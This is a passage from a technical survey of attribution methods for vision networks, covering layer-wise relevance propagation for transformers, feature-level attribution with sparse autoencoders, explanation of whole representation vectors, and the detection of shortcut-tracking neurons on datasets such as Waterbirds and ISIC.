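Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works all the way back to the pixels. It starts by giving the unit a relevance equal to its activation and giving every other unit in that layer zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has activation a_i and weight w_ij into neuron j, and z_j is the sum that neuron j computes, then

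R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε)] × R_j.

The small number ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that reached 5 by adding inputs of 4 and 1 passes four fifths of its relevance to the first and one fifth to the second. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for small amounts that ε and any constant terms absorb.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP follows a network's internal arithmetic, so it can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every image. If the question is which changes to the image would change the activation, the answer is the same for both networks, so at least one of the maps must be misleading. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how information passed through a particular network.

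### Relevance propagation through attention

Attention lets each token in a vision transformer collect information from all the others. The network computes a matrix of weights A and a matrix of values V from the tokens, then outputs O = A·V. Each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens' values, with weights from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A patch can therefore influence a distant token through the values it supplies or through its effect on the weights.

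Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to these operations. For each product of a weight and a content value, their rule splits the relevance equally between the two. The share that goes to the weight A_ji is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε),

where p runs over the entries of the content vector. The equal split follows from a Shapley calculation with a baseline of zero, so it is a convention for sharing credit and not a measurement of which factor mattered more. A softmax gives equal weights even when all its input scores are zero, so the method lets a constant term absorb part of the relevance there. Layers that rescale activations to a standard size pass their relevance on unchanged, because the usual linear approximation would lose about 99% of it. The whole map takes roughly one backward pass through the network, whereas covering patches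 takes at least one forward pass per patch.

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. They replaced image patches in the order each method ranked them, first starting with the most relevant and then starting with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the class score falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured each method by the area between the two score curves.

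| Method | Area between curves |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Earlier LRP for transformers | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 |
| Earlier LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

The γ-rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to positive contributions. It accounts for most of the improvement over earlier LRP, while the new treatment of attention adds only 0.13 on this network. The amount of extra weight needs tuning for each vision transformer. The comparison used class scores as targets, so the ranking of methods may differ for individual units.

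AttnLRP also ignores the positional encoding, a list of numbers that a transformer adds to each patch to mark its place in the image. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers overlook this encoding and therefore lose relevance that belongs to position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports early-layer features that tend to activate on particular rows, columns or patches. If a feature responds only to position, no region of the picture caused its activation, so any map that divides the activation among patches will be wrong. Integrated gradients would correctly give such a feature a total attribution of zero, because the feature is just as active on the baseline.

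### Relevance that passes through a unit

Concept relevance propagation sounds like attribution to a unit but has a different target. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from a class score and use LRP to work back to a chosen layer. There they set the relevance of every channel to zero except the one they are studying, and then continue to the pixels. The message from neuron j to its input i becomes

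R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j if j belongs to the chosen channel, and 0 otherwise,

where z_ij is the input's contribution to z_j. The map shows which pixels supported the class score by way of that channel, and its total is the channel's share of the score.

The invented network with h1 = b + 4s and h2 = 2b shows the difference. For a waterbird on water, attributing h1 directly gives 4 of its 5 points to the water, as before. The original class score is 8.5, of which 1.5·h1 = 7.5 comes through h1. Concept relevance propagation through h1 splits that 7.5 in the same 4:1 ratio, giving 6 to the water and 1.5 to the bird. If the readout changes to score = h2, the network no longer uses h1, so the concept relevance map becomes blank, while the direct map of h1 stays the same.

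In a convolutional network the two maps can also differ in shape, because the same channel can count for a class at one position and against it at another. Achtibat and colleagues examined four VGG-16 filters that respond to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the filters activated in similar places. Two filters for round buttons had mostly positive relevance for the class "remote control", one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth was active but had no relevance. For pictures of laptops, the relevance signs of the first three were almost reversed.

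Achtibat and colleagues also traced a suspected shortcut this way. Some ImageNet photographs carry a faint watermark, and the attribution map for a picture of a safe highlighted the band where one appeared. They found the filters with the most relevance in that band and set the top 20 to zero, one after another. The filters had contributed to the prediction but had not determined it. One of them also helped the model recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so its link to the watermark was specific to certain classes.

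In a user study, participants judged whether a classifier relied on a black border. With explanations from concept relevance propagation and example images, they detected the reliance 89% of the time and correctly ruled it out 73% of the time. With integrated gradients, the figures were 54% and 50%, close to guessing.

### Where a feature fires and what made it fire

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) form a hypothesis about a sparse-autoencoder feature from the patches where it is most active. They test it by changing the feature's value and observing the effect on the network's output. The test shows what the feature does later in the network, but not which part of the image activated it.

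The patch where a feature activates is a better guide to what caused the activation in early layers than in later ones. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* draws on 6,600 human-annotated features from all layers of three vision transformers. Early features mostly detect patterns inside a single patch. One corner detector, for example, does not respond when the corner is split between patches. Deeper features use more of the surrounding image, and one of them responds to the foreheads of many different animals. A late-layer token that began as a patch of water may therefore hold information about a bird elsewhere in the picture.

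Han and colleagues made this problem the subject of their 2025 paper, which introduced causal feature explanation (CaFE). They define the effective receptive field of feature k on image I as the set of all patches with their attribution scores,

ERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I},

where A(p | z_k, I) is the contribution of patch p to the feature's activation z_k. Any attribution method can supply A, and their main choice was AttnLRP. The term originally referred to the area of an image that has a noticeable influence on a unit, which is often much smaller than the area that could influence it. Here the scores belong to one activation on one image.

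They used the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in a version called ViT-L/14. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on 500 million patches from ImageNet. The autoencoder calculates its features from a token h as

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d)),

where W_e and b_d are learned. To explain a feature, they ran the image through the network, took the token where the feature was most active and propagated that activation back through the autoencoder's encoder and the transformer to the image patches.

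Han and colleagues' main example is a feature they labelled "Despair". In one picture its activation was highest on a patch of background floor, which had no connection with despair, but the attribution map traced it to spilled pills. They add that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face. If so, it resembles the unit that computes min(x₁, x₂), and a map that highlights only the pills does not show that the face was unnecessary.

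An insertion test evaluated the maps more broadly. The test starts from a blank image and adds patches of the original in order of their scores, recording the feature's activation after each step. Faster recovery gives a larger area under the activation curve. Patches ranked by attribution restored the activation faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation, across the layers tested. AttnLRP did better than KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients. The improvement over the activation ranking was modest for features that fire close to their apparent cause.

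Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not fit the attribution map. Before layer 9, these non-local features were rare and all belonged to the class token, a summary token that does not correspond to any patch. Their proportion peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The non-local features included ones for knights in armour and for the number three.

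So even in layer 22, most of the features Han and colleagues inspected fired in places that agreed with the attribution map. If the 100 features were a random sample, the 14% figure would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 22%. But the first 100 are probably not a random sample, because Matryoshka autoencoders train the earliest features to reconstruct the representation without the later ones, which tends to make the early features broader. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. The count depends on the attribution method too, because it records disagreements between two maps. If AttnLRP wrongly moved the evidence away from a background patch, the feature would count as non-local.

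Even a correctly identified region doesn't show which of its properties activated the feature. Gu and colleagues show two features that are active on nearly identical images and areas, although one depends on whether a pattern is present and the other on how dense it is. Their benchmark for reconstructed images excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it provides little evidence about features that track background shortcuts.

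### From "causal" to "attributional"

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, extended the method and combined it with sharing ratios, a technique from their own 2024 work for tracing evidence through convolutional networks. They treat all the channels at one position as a single vector v_j. The network calculates this vector by adding contributions v̂_ij from positions i in the previous layer, and the sharing ratio measures how far each contribution points in the direction of the total:

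μ_ij = (v̂_ij · v_j) / ‖v_j‖².

The ratios for each position add up to 1. If two contributions are (3, 0) and (0, 4), their total is (3, 4) and their ratios are 9/25 and 16/25. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives a map of the pixels that produced the vector.

This map explains the whole vector at a position, and one direction within the vector may have a different source. Take the invented units u1 = 4s + b and u2 = 4s − b, which equal 5 and 3 for a waterbird on water. The background term 4s contributes (4, 4) and the bird term b contributes (1, −1), so their sharing ratios are 32/34 and 2/34. The map would attribute 94% of the vector to the background. But the difference u1 − u2, from which a readout can recognise the bird, depends only on the bird. A researcher who wants to explain that difference has to make it the target in place of the whole vector.

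Kim and colleagues use sharing ratios only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, they use AttnLRP, which gives each patch a score for every channel. They combine these scores by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, which removes the signs. A patch with channel scores of 1 and −1 gets 1.41, and one with two scores of 0.4 gets 0.57. Simple addition would give 0 and 0.8, reversing the order. The map can therefore highlight a patch whose positive and negative contributions cancel out.

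The extended method is most useful for class-token features, because the class token gathers information from the whole image and so has no most active patch. For a feature labelled "Green Image", the attribution maps highlighted green areas throughout the scene. For the number three feature, the most active patches had no obvious connection, but the maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in another.

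Gu and colleagues trace class-token features to other features as well as to image regions. They calculate the gradient of the class-token feature with respect to each patch's representation and keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient size. Within those patches, they look for sparse-autoencoder features that are active and influential. They then shift the patch representations along these features' directions and check whether the class-token feature changes.

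Kim and colleagues kept the acronym of the 2025 method, now written CAFE, but changed its meaning from "causal feature explanation" to "concept-anchored feature explanation". They now refer mostly to "attributional evidence", whereas the earlier paper described patches that causally drive an activation. They describe the insertion test as a proxy for sufficiency, disclaim "formal causal identification" and leave tests with interventions to future work. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the feature-level experiments are largely unchanged, with the same CLIP encoder, kind of autoencoder and insertion test.

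### Testing whether the traced region is the cause

An insertion test changes the image, so it provides some causal evidence. If a few patches on a blank canvas restore a feature's activation, they are sufficient to activate it under those conditions. They may not be necessary in the original photograph, where other patches could produce the same activation. The test image is also unusual, since the network has rarely if ever seen isolated patches on a blank canvas. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a general form of this problem in 2017. They found no empirical test that could distinguish whether an odd result from a perturbation test came from the altered image, the network or the attribution method.

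The test also favours methods that divide credit equally between regions that are jointly needed. If a feature activates only when both pills and a face are present, integrated gradients may give all the credit to one of them and rank the other alongside irrelevant patches. The activation then recovers slowly, even though the map is correct by the method's own definition. A method that divides the credit equally ranks both near the top and scores better.

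Tests that compare a map with the outline of an object have a different weakness. If a classifier relies on the background, an accurate map should fall outside the object and would score badly. Kim and colleagues evaluated their class-score maps for convolutional networks on 752 ImageNet pictures, partly by the share of positive credit inside the object. On a ResNet50, their best version scored 0.58 and Grad-CAM 0.42. They also zeroed 200 random pixels at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the credit those pixels had received. Their best correlation on the ResNet50 was 0.14, against 0.13 for Grad-CAM, so their maps were much better at locating objects but only slightly better at predicting the effect of zeroing pixels.

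The "Despair" example is open to a similar bias. The map seems right because pills have more to do with despair than a floor does. When a model relies on a shortcut, the less plausible region may be the real cause. Suppose a feature is most active on a patch of water beside a waterbird. Attention may have carried information about the bird to that patch, or the water itself may have activated the feature. A map that highlights the bird would look convincing in either case, but it would hide a shortcut if the water was the cause.

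To illustrate the problem, the table gives the activations of three invented features at the same background patch when only the bird or only the background changes.

| Image | Water activates it | Bird activates it | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If bird and background always match, only the first and last rows occur, and the three features are indistinguishable. For the last row, a correct attribution map would give all 4 points to the water for the first feature and to the bird for the second. For the third feature, Shapley values would give 2 points to the water and 2 to the bird.

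A blank canvas is a poor substitute for the two middle rows, particularly when the patch where the feature fires may itself be a cause. If the canvas contains the bird but leaves the water patch blank, the feature may stay off because it depends on water, or because a blank patch collects information from other patches in an unusual way. Replacing the water with land makes a more ordinary picture and tests the first explanation more directly. Le and colleagues made this kind of swap when they showed a trained network the same birds on both backgrounds, although they recorded the network's outputs and not the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature.

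A planted shortcut would make the test stricter. Experimenters could add a small mark to the training images of one class, train the network, fit a sparse autoencoder and look for features that are active on or near the mark. Because they know which pixels belong to the mark, they could remove it, measure how much each feature changes and compare that change with the attribution map's values for those pixels. They could also move the mark away from where the feature fires, to see whether the activation moves with the mark or stays on the object. Neither Han and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues included a planted shortcut in their feature-level tests. Attribution maps for class scores have failed some tests of this kind, so maps for individual features need the same check.

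## How is a whole representation vector attributed to the image?

Attribution methods explain a single number, but a representation vector contains hundreds or thousands. Networks trained on unlabelled images have no class score to explain, and people use their representations whole, to search for similar pictures, sort them into clusters or train classifiers for new tasks. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that the entries of such a vector have no known meaning, so the user has no principled way to choose among them. The usual solution is to explain the whole vector's similarity to a reference. If a shortcut dominates the vector, the resulting attribution map depends heavily on which reference the researcher chose.

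### Similarity to the image's own representation

The simplest reference is the image itself. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, cover random parts of an image and measure how similar the representation stays to the original. Each mask M starts as a coarse grid of random zeros and ones, which the method enlarges smoothly to the size of the image. The importance of the pixel at position (i, j) is

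R_ij = E_M[s(f(x), f(x ⊙ M)) × M_ij],

where f(x) is the representation of image x, x ⊙ M is the masked copy and M_ij is the pixel's visibility, from 0 to 1. E_M is the average over masks. The similarity s is the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way. A pixel scores highly if the representation tends to stay similar when the pixel is visible.

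In an invented example where the background dominates, a bird classifier's representation has four entries, for water, land, waterbird and landbird. The entry for the background present is 4, the entry for the bird present is 1, and the other two are 0, so a waterbird on water gives (4, 0, 1, 0). Hiding the bird leaves (4, 0, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original. Hiding the water leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), which has a similarity of only 0.24.

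If the masks hide each region independently half the time, and a blank picture counts as a similarity of zero, RELAX gives the water a score of 0.49 and the bird 0.31. A region with no influence gets 0.28, because every pixel receives some credit for the average similarity. On a colour scale that runs from the lowest score to the highest, the bird would be barely visible, even though a readout that compares the vector's last two entries would classify every bird correctly.

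Such small differences are also hard to estimate. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula for the number of masks, ln(2/δ) / (2t²) for an error t and a failure probability δ, gives an error of about 0.03 for 3,000 masks, which is nearly as large as the bird's 0.034 advantage over an irrelevant region. An error of 0.01 would require about 26,500 masks. The formula describes a worst case, so the typical error is smaller.

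Crabbé and van der Schaar use a dot product instead of a cosine. They keep the original representation f(x) fixed and define a function of any altered image x̃:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃) = Σ_j f_j(x) f_j(x̃).

Since g outputs a single number, integrated gradients, Shapley values and similar methods can explain it directly. This label-free importance is the same as making one map per neuron in the representation, weighting each map by the neuron's activation, and adding them up, so inactive neurons contribute nothing and strongly active ones count most. For methods with the completeness property, the scores add up to the squared length of the representation, minus a constant that depends on the baseline.

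In the invented classifier, g is 4 times the water entry plus the waterbird entry. The water gets 16 of the 17 points of credit and the bird gets 1. As with variance, a small share of the credit does not mean the output depends little on the feature.

### Similarity to a corpus and a foil

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose the reference. Their method, COCOA, needs a corpus, which is a set of images that the explained image might resemble, and a foil, a set to contrast it with. The explanation target is

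γ(x) = mean of s(f(x), f(c)) over corpus images c − mean of s(f(x), f(v)) over foil images v.

Because cosine similarity is a dot product of vectors scaled to length 1, the formula simplifies to

γ(x) = [f(x) / ‖f(x)‖] · (mean scaled corpus vector − mean scaled foil vector).

The bracket on the right is a fixed direction pointing from the foil towards the corpus. COCOA therefore scales the vector to length 1 and reduces it to its projection onto that direction. The map shows which pixels move the representation in that direction.

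Lin and colleagues tested this on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, with a ResNet18 that had learned the labels. The corpus was 100 training images from one class and the foil was 1,500 random training images. Their insertion test started from a blurred X-ray and recorded the network's probability for the corpus class. A deletion test did the reverse, blurring the highest-scoring pixels first, so a good map gives a low score there. These are the results with integrated gradients:

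| Explanation target | Insertion, same class as corpus | Deletion, same class | Insertion, other class | Deletion, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own representation (label-free) | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.394 | 0.481 |
| Own representation minus foil | 0.690 | 0.453 | 0.354 | 0.518 |
| Corpus only | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.262 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.807 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.213 |
| Random scores | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.406 | 0.407 |

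For images from the corpus class, the label-free map barely beat random scores on insertion. For images from the other class, it did worse than random, as expected, because it highlights whatever makes the X-ray resemble itself. Neither a corpus nor a foil alone accounted for most of COCOA's improvement. COCOA did worse than the label-free map on small photographs from CIFAR-10 with a network trained without labels, where its insertion score with integrated gradients was 0.386, against 0.403 for the label-free map.

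The test measures how well a map finds pixels that raise the class probability, whether those pixels show a fracture or a hospital tag. If the network recognised abnormal X-rays by a tag, a map that highlighted the tag would score well. COCOA's advantage on MURA is therefore evidence that it explains the distinction between the two sets of images, but the sets may differ in a shortcut cue.

### Choosing a foil for Waterbirds

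The four-entry classifier shows how much the choice of foil matters. Every row of the table explains the same picture, a waterbird on water, and uses plain dot products to keep the arithmetic simple. The last row assumes a training set with equal numbers of each bird type, where 95% of birds appear on the matching background.

| Corpus | Foil | Credit to water | Credit to bird |
|---|---|---|---|
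| Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | 16 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | 16 | 0 |
| Random training waterbirds | Random training images | 7.2 | 0.5 |

With landbirds on land as the foil, the corpus and foil differ in both bird and background, and the map mixes the two in the same proportion as the label-free map. With landbirds on water, the water contributes equally to both sets and cancels out, leaving the bird. With waterbirds on land, the bird cancels out, leaving the background. The last row uses the same set-up as Lin and colleagues' X-ray experiment, with a corpus chosen by label and a random foil. The background still receives 94% of the attribution, because choosing images by label brings the training correlation into the corpus.

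With cosine similarity, the cancellation is less exact. Against landbirds on water, the full picture scores 0.06. Blanking out the water raises the score to 0.24, because it shortens the vector and so makes the bird a larger part of it. The map would give the water negative credit, and a reader might conclude that water counts against "waterbird". If we replace the water with land, the vector keeps its length and the score stays at 0.06.

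The cancellation also assumes that water adds the same vector behind a landbird as behind a waterbird. If the network's response to a waterbird on water is not the sum of its responses to each, the non-additive part of the background's effect remains in the map. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested for additivity in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 composite pictures, and compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. For similarly designed vision transformers, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, which both learn from captioned images. It was 0.72 for a network trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

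These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a network could score well while ignoring the object. If it gave each composite the same vector as its background, it would score √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine similarity between the object's and the background's vectors. That is 0.71 when the two vectors are unrelated and 0.87 when c is 0.5. Zaazou and Thomas note that the vectors of natural images occupy a narrow cone, so c is probably well above zero. Their second measurement is more convincing. When they averaged the vectors of one object over more and more random backgrounds, the average moved towards the vector for a text description of the object and away from those for the backgrounds. This supports using large corpora and foils with the same mix of water scenes, but it does not show that backgrounds cancel exactly for one picture.

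Even with perfect additivity, the foil cancels only a cue that someone already suspects. It also requires suitable images. When every training bird matches its background, the training set has no landbirds on water, so a researcher would need to create those images by pasting the two together. CLIP maps images and captions to the same space, so captions can replace the images. Lin and colleagues used captions to highlight a bee in contrast to a flower, and a mountain in contrast to clouds.

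### What makes two images similar

Another option is to explain why the network gives two particular images similar representations. A map of one image shows which of its regions contribute to the similarity, but not what they match in the other image. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) therefore argues for attributing similarity to pairs of features instead of single ones.

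*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced a method of this kind, BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to the dot product f(x) · f(x′) of two images. In practice, the method computes an ordinary relevance map for each entry k of the representation, once for each image, and combines them:

score of pixel p in x and pixel q in x′ = Σ_k LRP_p(f_k(x)) × LRP_q(f_k(x′)).

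A pair of pixels, one from each image, scores highly if both activate the same entries. Two images with d pixels each give d² scores, so researchers sum the scores over patches and draw the strongest as lines between the images. For two waterbirds on water in the four-entry classifier, the line between the two stretches of water would have a weight of 16 and the line between the birds a weight of 1.

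Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in networks trained without task labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions. They first studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, by training a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of the negative scans came from a large American collection, and all the positive ones from a smaller collection hosted on GitHub. For pairs of positive scans, the BiLRP maps connected the text annotations printed on them.

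The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub scans, where it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negatives. With so few scans, that 40% error rate is imprecise. The errors are consistent with the explanation suggested by the maps, but the two collections differ in more than text, so the accuracy figures alone can't show that the annotations caused the errors.

The tests on ordinary photographs provide better evidence. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks that learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, relied on the truck. For pictures of people holding fish, all three networks focused on the people and hardly responded to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on each representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds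 of fish, and tested them where the artefact no longer helped:

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Adding a logo changes the image directly, so the truck result shows that the output relies on the cue. The logo probably did not just cover useful parts of the trucks, because the other networks lost almost nothing. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels that responded most to text from an early layer of CLIP, accuracy with the logo returned to 85.0%. The fish result is weaker evidence because they selected pictures instead of altering them. Pictures with people may be harder for other reasons, and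 even the network trained with labels lost two points.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. Text in a picture often helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the frame usually appears in both. A classifier built on such a representation can inherit the bias even if its own training set is balanced differently.

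### Cues that fill the whole image

Some shortcuts have no location for a map to highlight. Kauffmann and colleagues found one in D2Neighbors, a program that detects manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph is from pictures of flawless products. Pixel maps put most of the credit on the defects, with some scattered over the background. By splitting the credit by spatial frequency as well as by position, they traced the scattered part to fine-grained detail across the picture. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths such detail, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, although the new images were of better quality. D2Neighbors compares pixels directly, but the switch also affected PatchCore, which compares representations from a pretrained network. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

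Microscope images of tissue have a similar problem because each hospital stains and scans its samples differently, which affects every patch of a slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten networks trained on such images and found that their representations grouped slides more strongly by hospital than by biology. The hospital was easier to predict than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these representations made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of another class from the same hospital. Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 networks and found none that was fully robust, according to a summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

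In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects diagnoses. They froze six pathology networks and trained slide classifiers on their representations, using training sets with five levels of correlation between hospital and diagnosis, from none to the maximum possible. They kept the number of training slides constant and used test sets in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated. Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose. With one standard way of combining patches, balanced accuracy averaged over all levels and four datasets ranged from 85.0% for CONCH to 67.3% for KAIKO, whose representations also encoded the hospital most strongly.

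How strongly a representation encodes the hospital did not reliably predict accuracy on a single task. KEEP's representation was one of the two least affected by hospital, yet the network averaged only 54.8% on one breast cancer dataset, the lowest of the six and close to chance. That average reflects both resistance to the shortcut and how well the representation suits the task, so it doesn't show which of the two failed.

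An attribution map that highlights tissue would look sensible whether the network was responding to the cells or to the stain. COCOA could help if the corpus and foil came from the same hospital, for the same reason that landbirds on water work as a foil for waterbirds on water.

### Removing concepts instead of pixels

RELAX and other masking methods assume that if a masked copy keeps a similar representation, the visible part contains what mattered. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about this assumption. In several widely used networks, a search procedure produced almost empty images whose representations were closer to a target category than those of real photographs. When these images were gradually blended into real photographs, the similarity dropped sharply before recovering, so they seem to be isolated exceptions. Random masks would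 rarely produce such an image, but a search for the smallest set of patches that preserves the similarity might.

Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, edit the representation instead of masking the image. They train a sparse autoencoder, subtract one feature's contribution from the first image's vector and record how much the two images' similarity falls. They repeat this for the second image and add the two drops. To compare this method with masking, they made collages of four small pictures and removed one picture either by covering it or by subtracting its feature. They then scored how far each result lay from ordinary representations. With DINOv2, subtraction scored 0.65, while six kinds of covering scored between 1.06 and 1.71. Subtraction also stayed closer to ordinary representations in the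 other five networks.

The method can identify the features that make two vectors similar without a foil or a suspected cue, but it doesn't trace those features back to the image. Roberts and colleagues illustrate each feature with the regions where it is most active, but in the deeper layers of a vision transformer those regions may not be what activated it.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, shift one sparse-autoencoder feature to the edge of its normal range, turn the edited vector back into an image and check whether a given classifier changes its answer. They also confirm that the feature moved as intended in the new image. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, the feature that dominated the photographs stood for trains in general and revealed nothing about the decision.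 They then ranked features by how often each changed the answer and found one, automatically labelled "tracks", that did so in 40 images. The generated images showed that this label was too broad, because the feature responded to a central view down a receding track, not to rails in general.

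## Which neurons and directions carry the shortcut, and do they carry anything else?

If a few units carried a shortcut and nothing else, researchers could easily remove it by switching off only those units. To find out whether such units exist, they need a rule for deciding which units track the cue. The usual rules rely on a unit's attribution map, the images that activate it most, or both.

### The neuron spurious score

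Le and colleagues introduced the neuron spurious score, or s-score, in their 2025 study. It measures how much of a neuron's attribution map falls on the cue, so it requires a mask that marks the cue's pixels in every image. For neuron i and image j, they make a Grad-CAM map with the neuron's activation as the explanation target. They keep only the pixels above a threshold, which turns the map into a grid b_ij of ones and zeros, and calculate the share of these pixels that lies inside the mask m_j. The score is the average share over N images,

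s_i = (1/N) Σ_j [Σ b_ij m_j / Σ b_ij],

where the inner sums run over pixels. Le and colleagues used 50 random training images from each dataset.

This example uses two invented neurons and four skin photographs that each contain a lesion and a coloured patch. In every photograph, each neuron's map highlights 10 cells of a coarse grid.

| Photograph | Neuron A, cells on the patch | Neuron B, cells on the patch |
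|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron A's average score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.5, and neuron B's is also 0.5. But A's map sometimes covers mostly the patch and sometimes mostly the lesion, while B's always covers some of both. Interpreting a middling score therefore requires looking at the individual maps.

The score also depends on the size of the cue. A highlighted region placed at random would score, on average, the fraction of the picture that the mask covers. On Waterbirds the mask covers the whole background, so a neuron could score above 0.5 without favouring the background. A small patch on a skin photograph has a much lower chance level, so the same score is stronger evidence that a neuron favours the patch.

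### Patches on skin photographs

ISIC is a collection of skin photographs labelled benign or malignant. In the version Le and colleagues used, a coloured calibration patch appears in 47% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. They inserted patches into malignant test images. A ResNet18 recognised 57% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

t-SNE plots place similar vectors near each other. In plots of the final representations, the ResNet18 separated the classes on both ISIC and Waterbirds, but images within each class clustered by cue. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, images with the same cue blended together across classes, even though training accuracy was close to 99%. Like other summaries based on distance, these clusters do not show that the output relies on the cue.

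Individual neurons of the ResNet18 scored between 0.0 and 0.8 on ISIC. Those below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion, and those above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch. Neurons in the middle range, such as neuron A, highlighted either the lesion or the patch, depending on the image. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, an earlier paper by the same group, described the same three types. It found its patch-only neurons among those that refitting the readout had switched off, and reported that refitting could not deal with the mixed ones.

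Le and colleagues then cut the connections between the readout and every neuron that scored above 0.7. They did this with the original readout and with one refitted on balanced groups:

| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Original, high-scoring neurons cut | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Refitted readout | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
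| Refitted readout, high-scoring neurons cut | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Cutting the neurons improved the worst group by only 3 and 5 percentage points in the two cases, while refitting alone added 14 points. If the high-scoring neurons had been the only ones encoding the patch, cutting them would have closed the 20-point gap between malignant images with and without a patch.

The average score of the remaining neurons is also a poor guide to how much the model relies on the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting, the refit that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 37% to 71%. It set 80% of the readout's weights to zero, but the average score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network, reached a similar 73% with an average score of 0.18.

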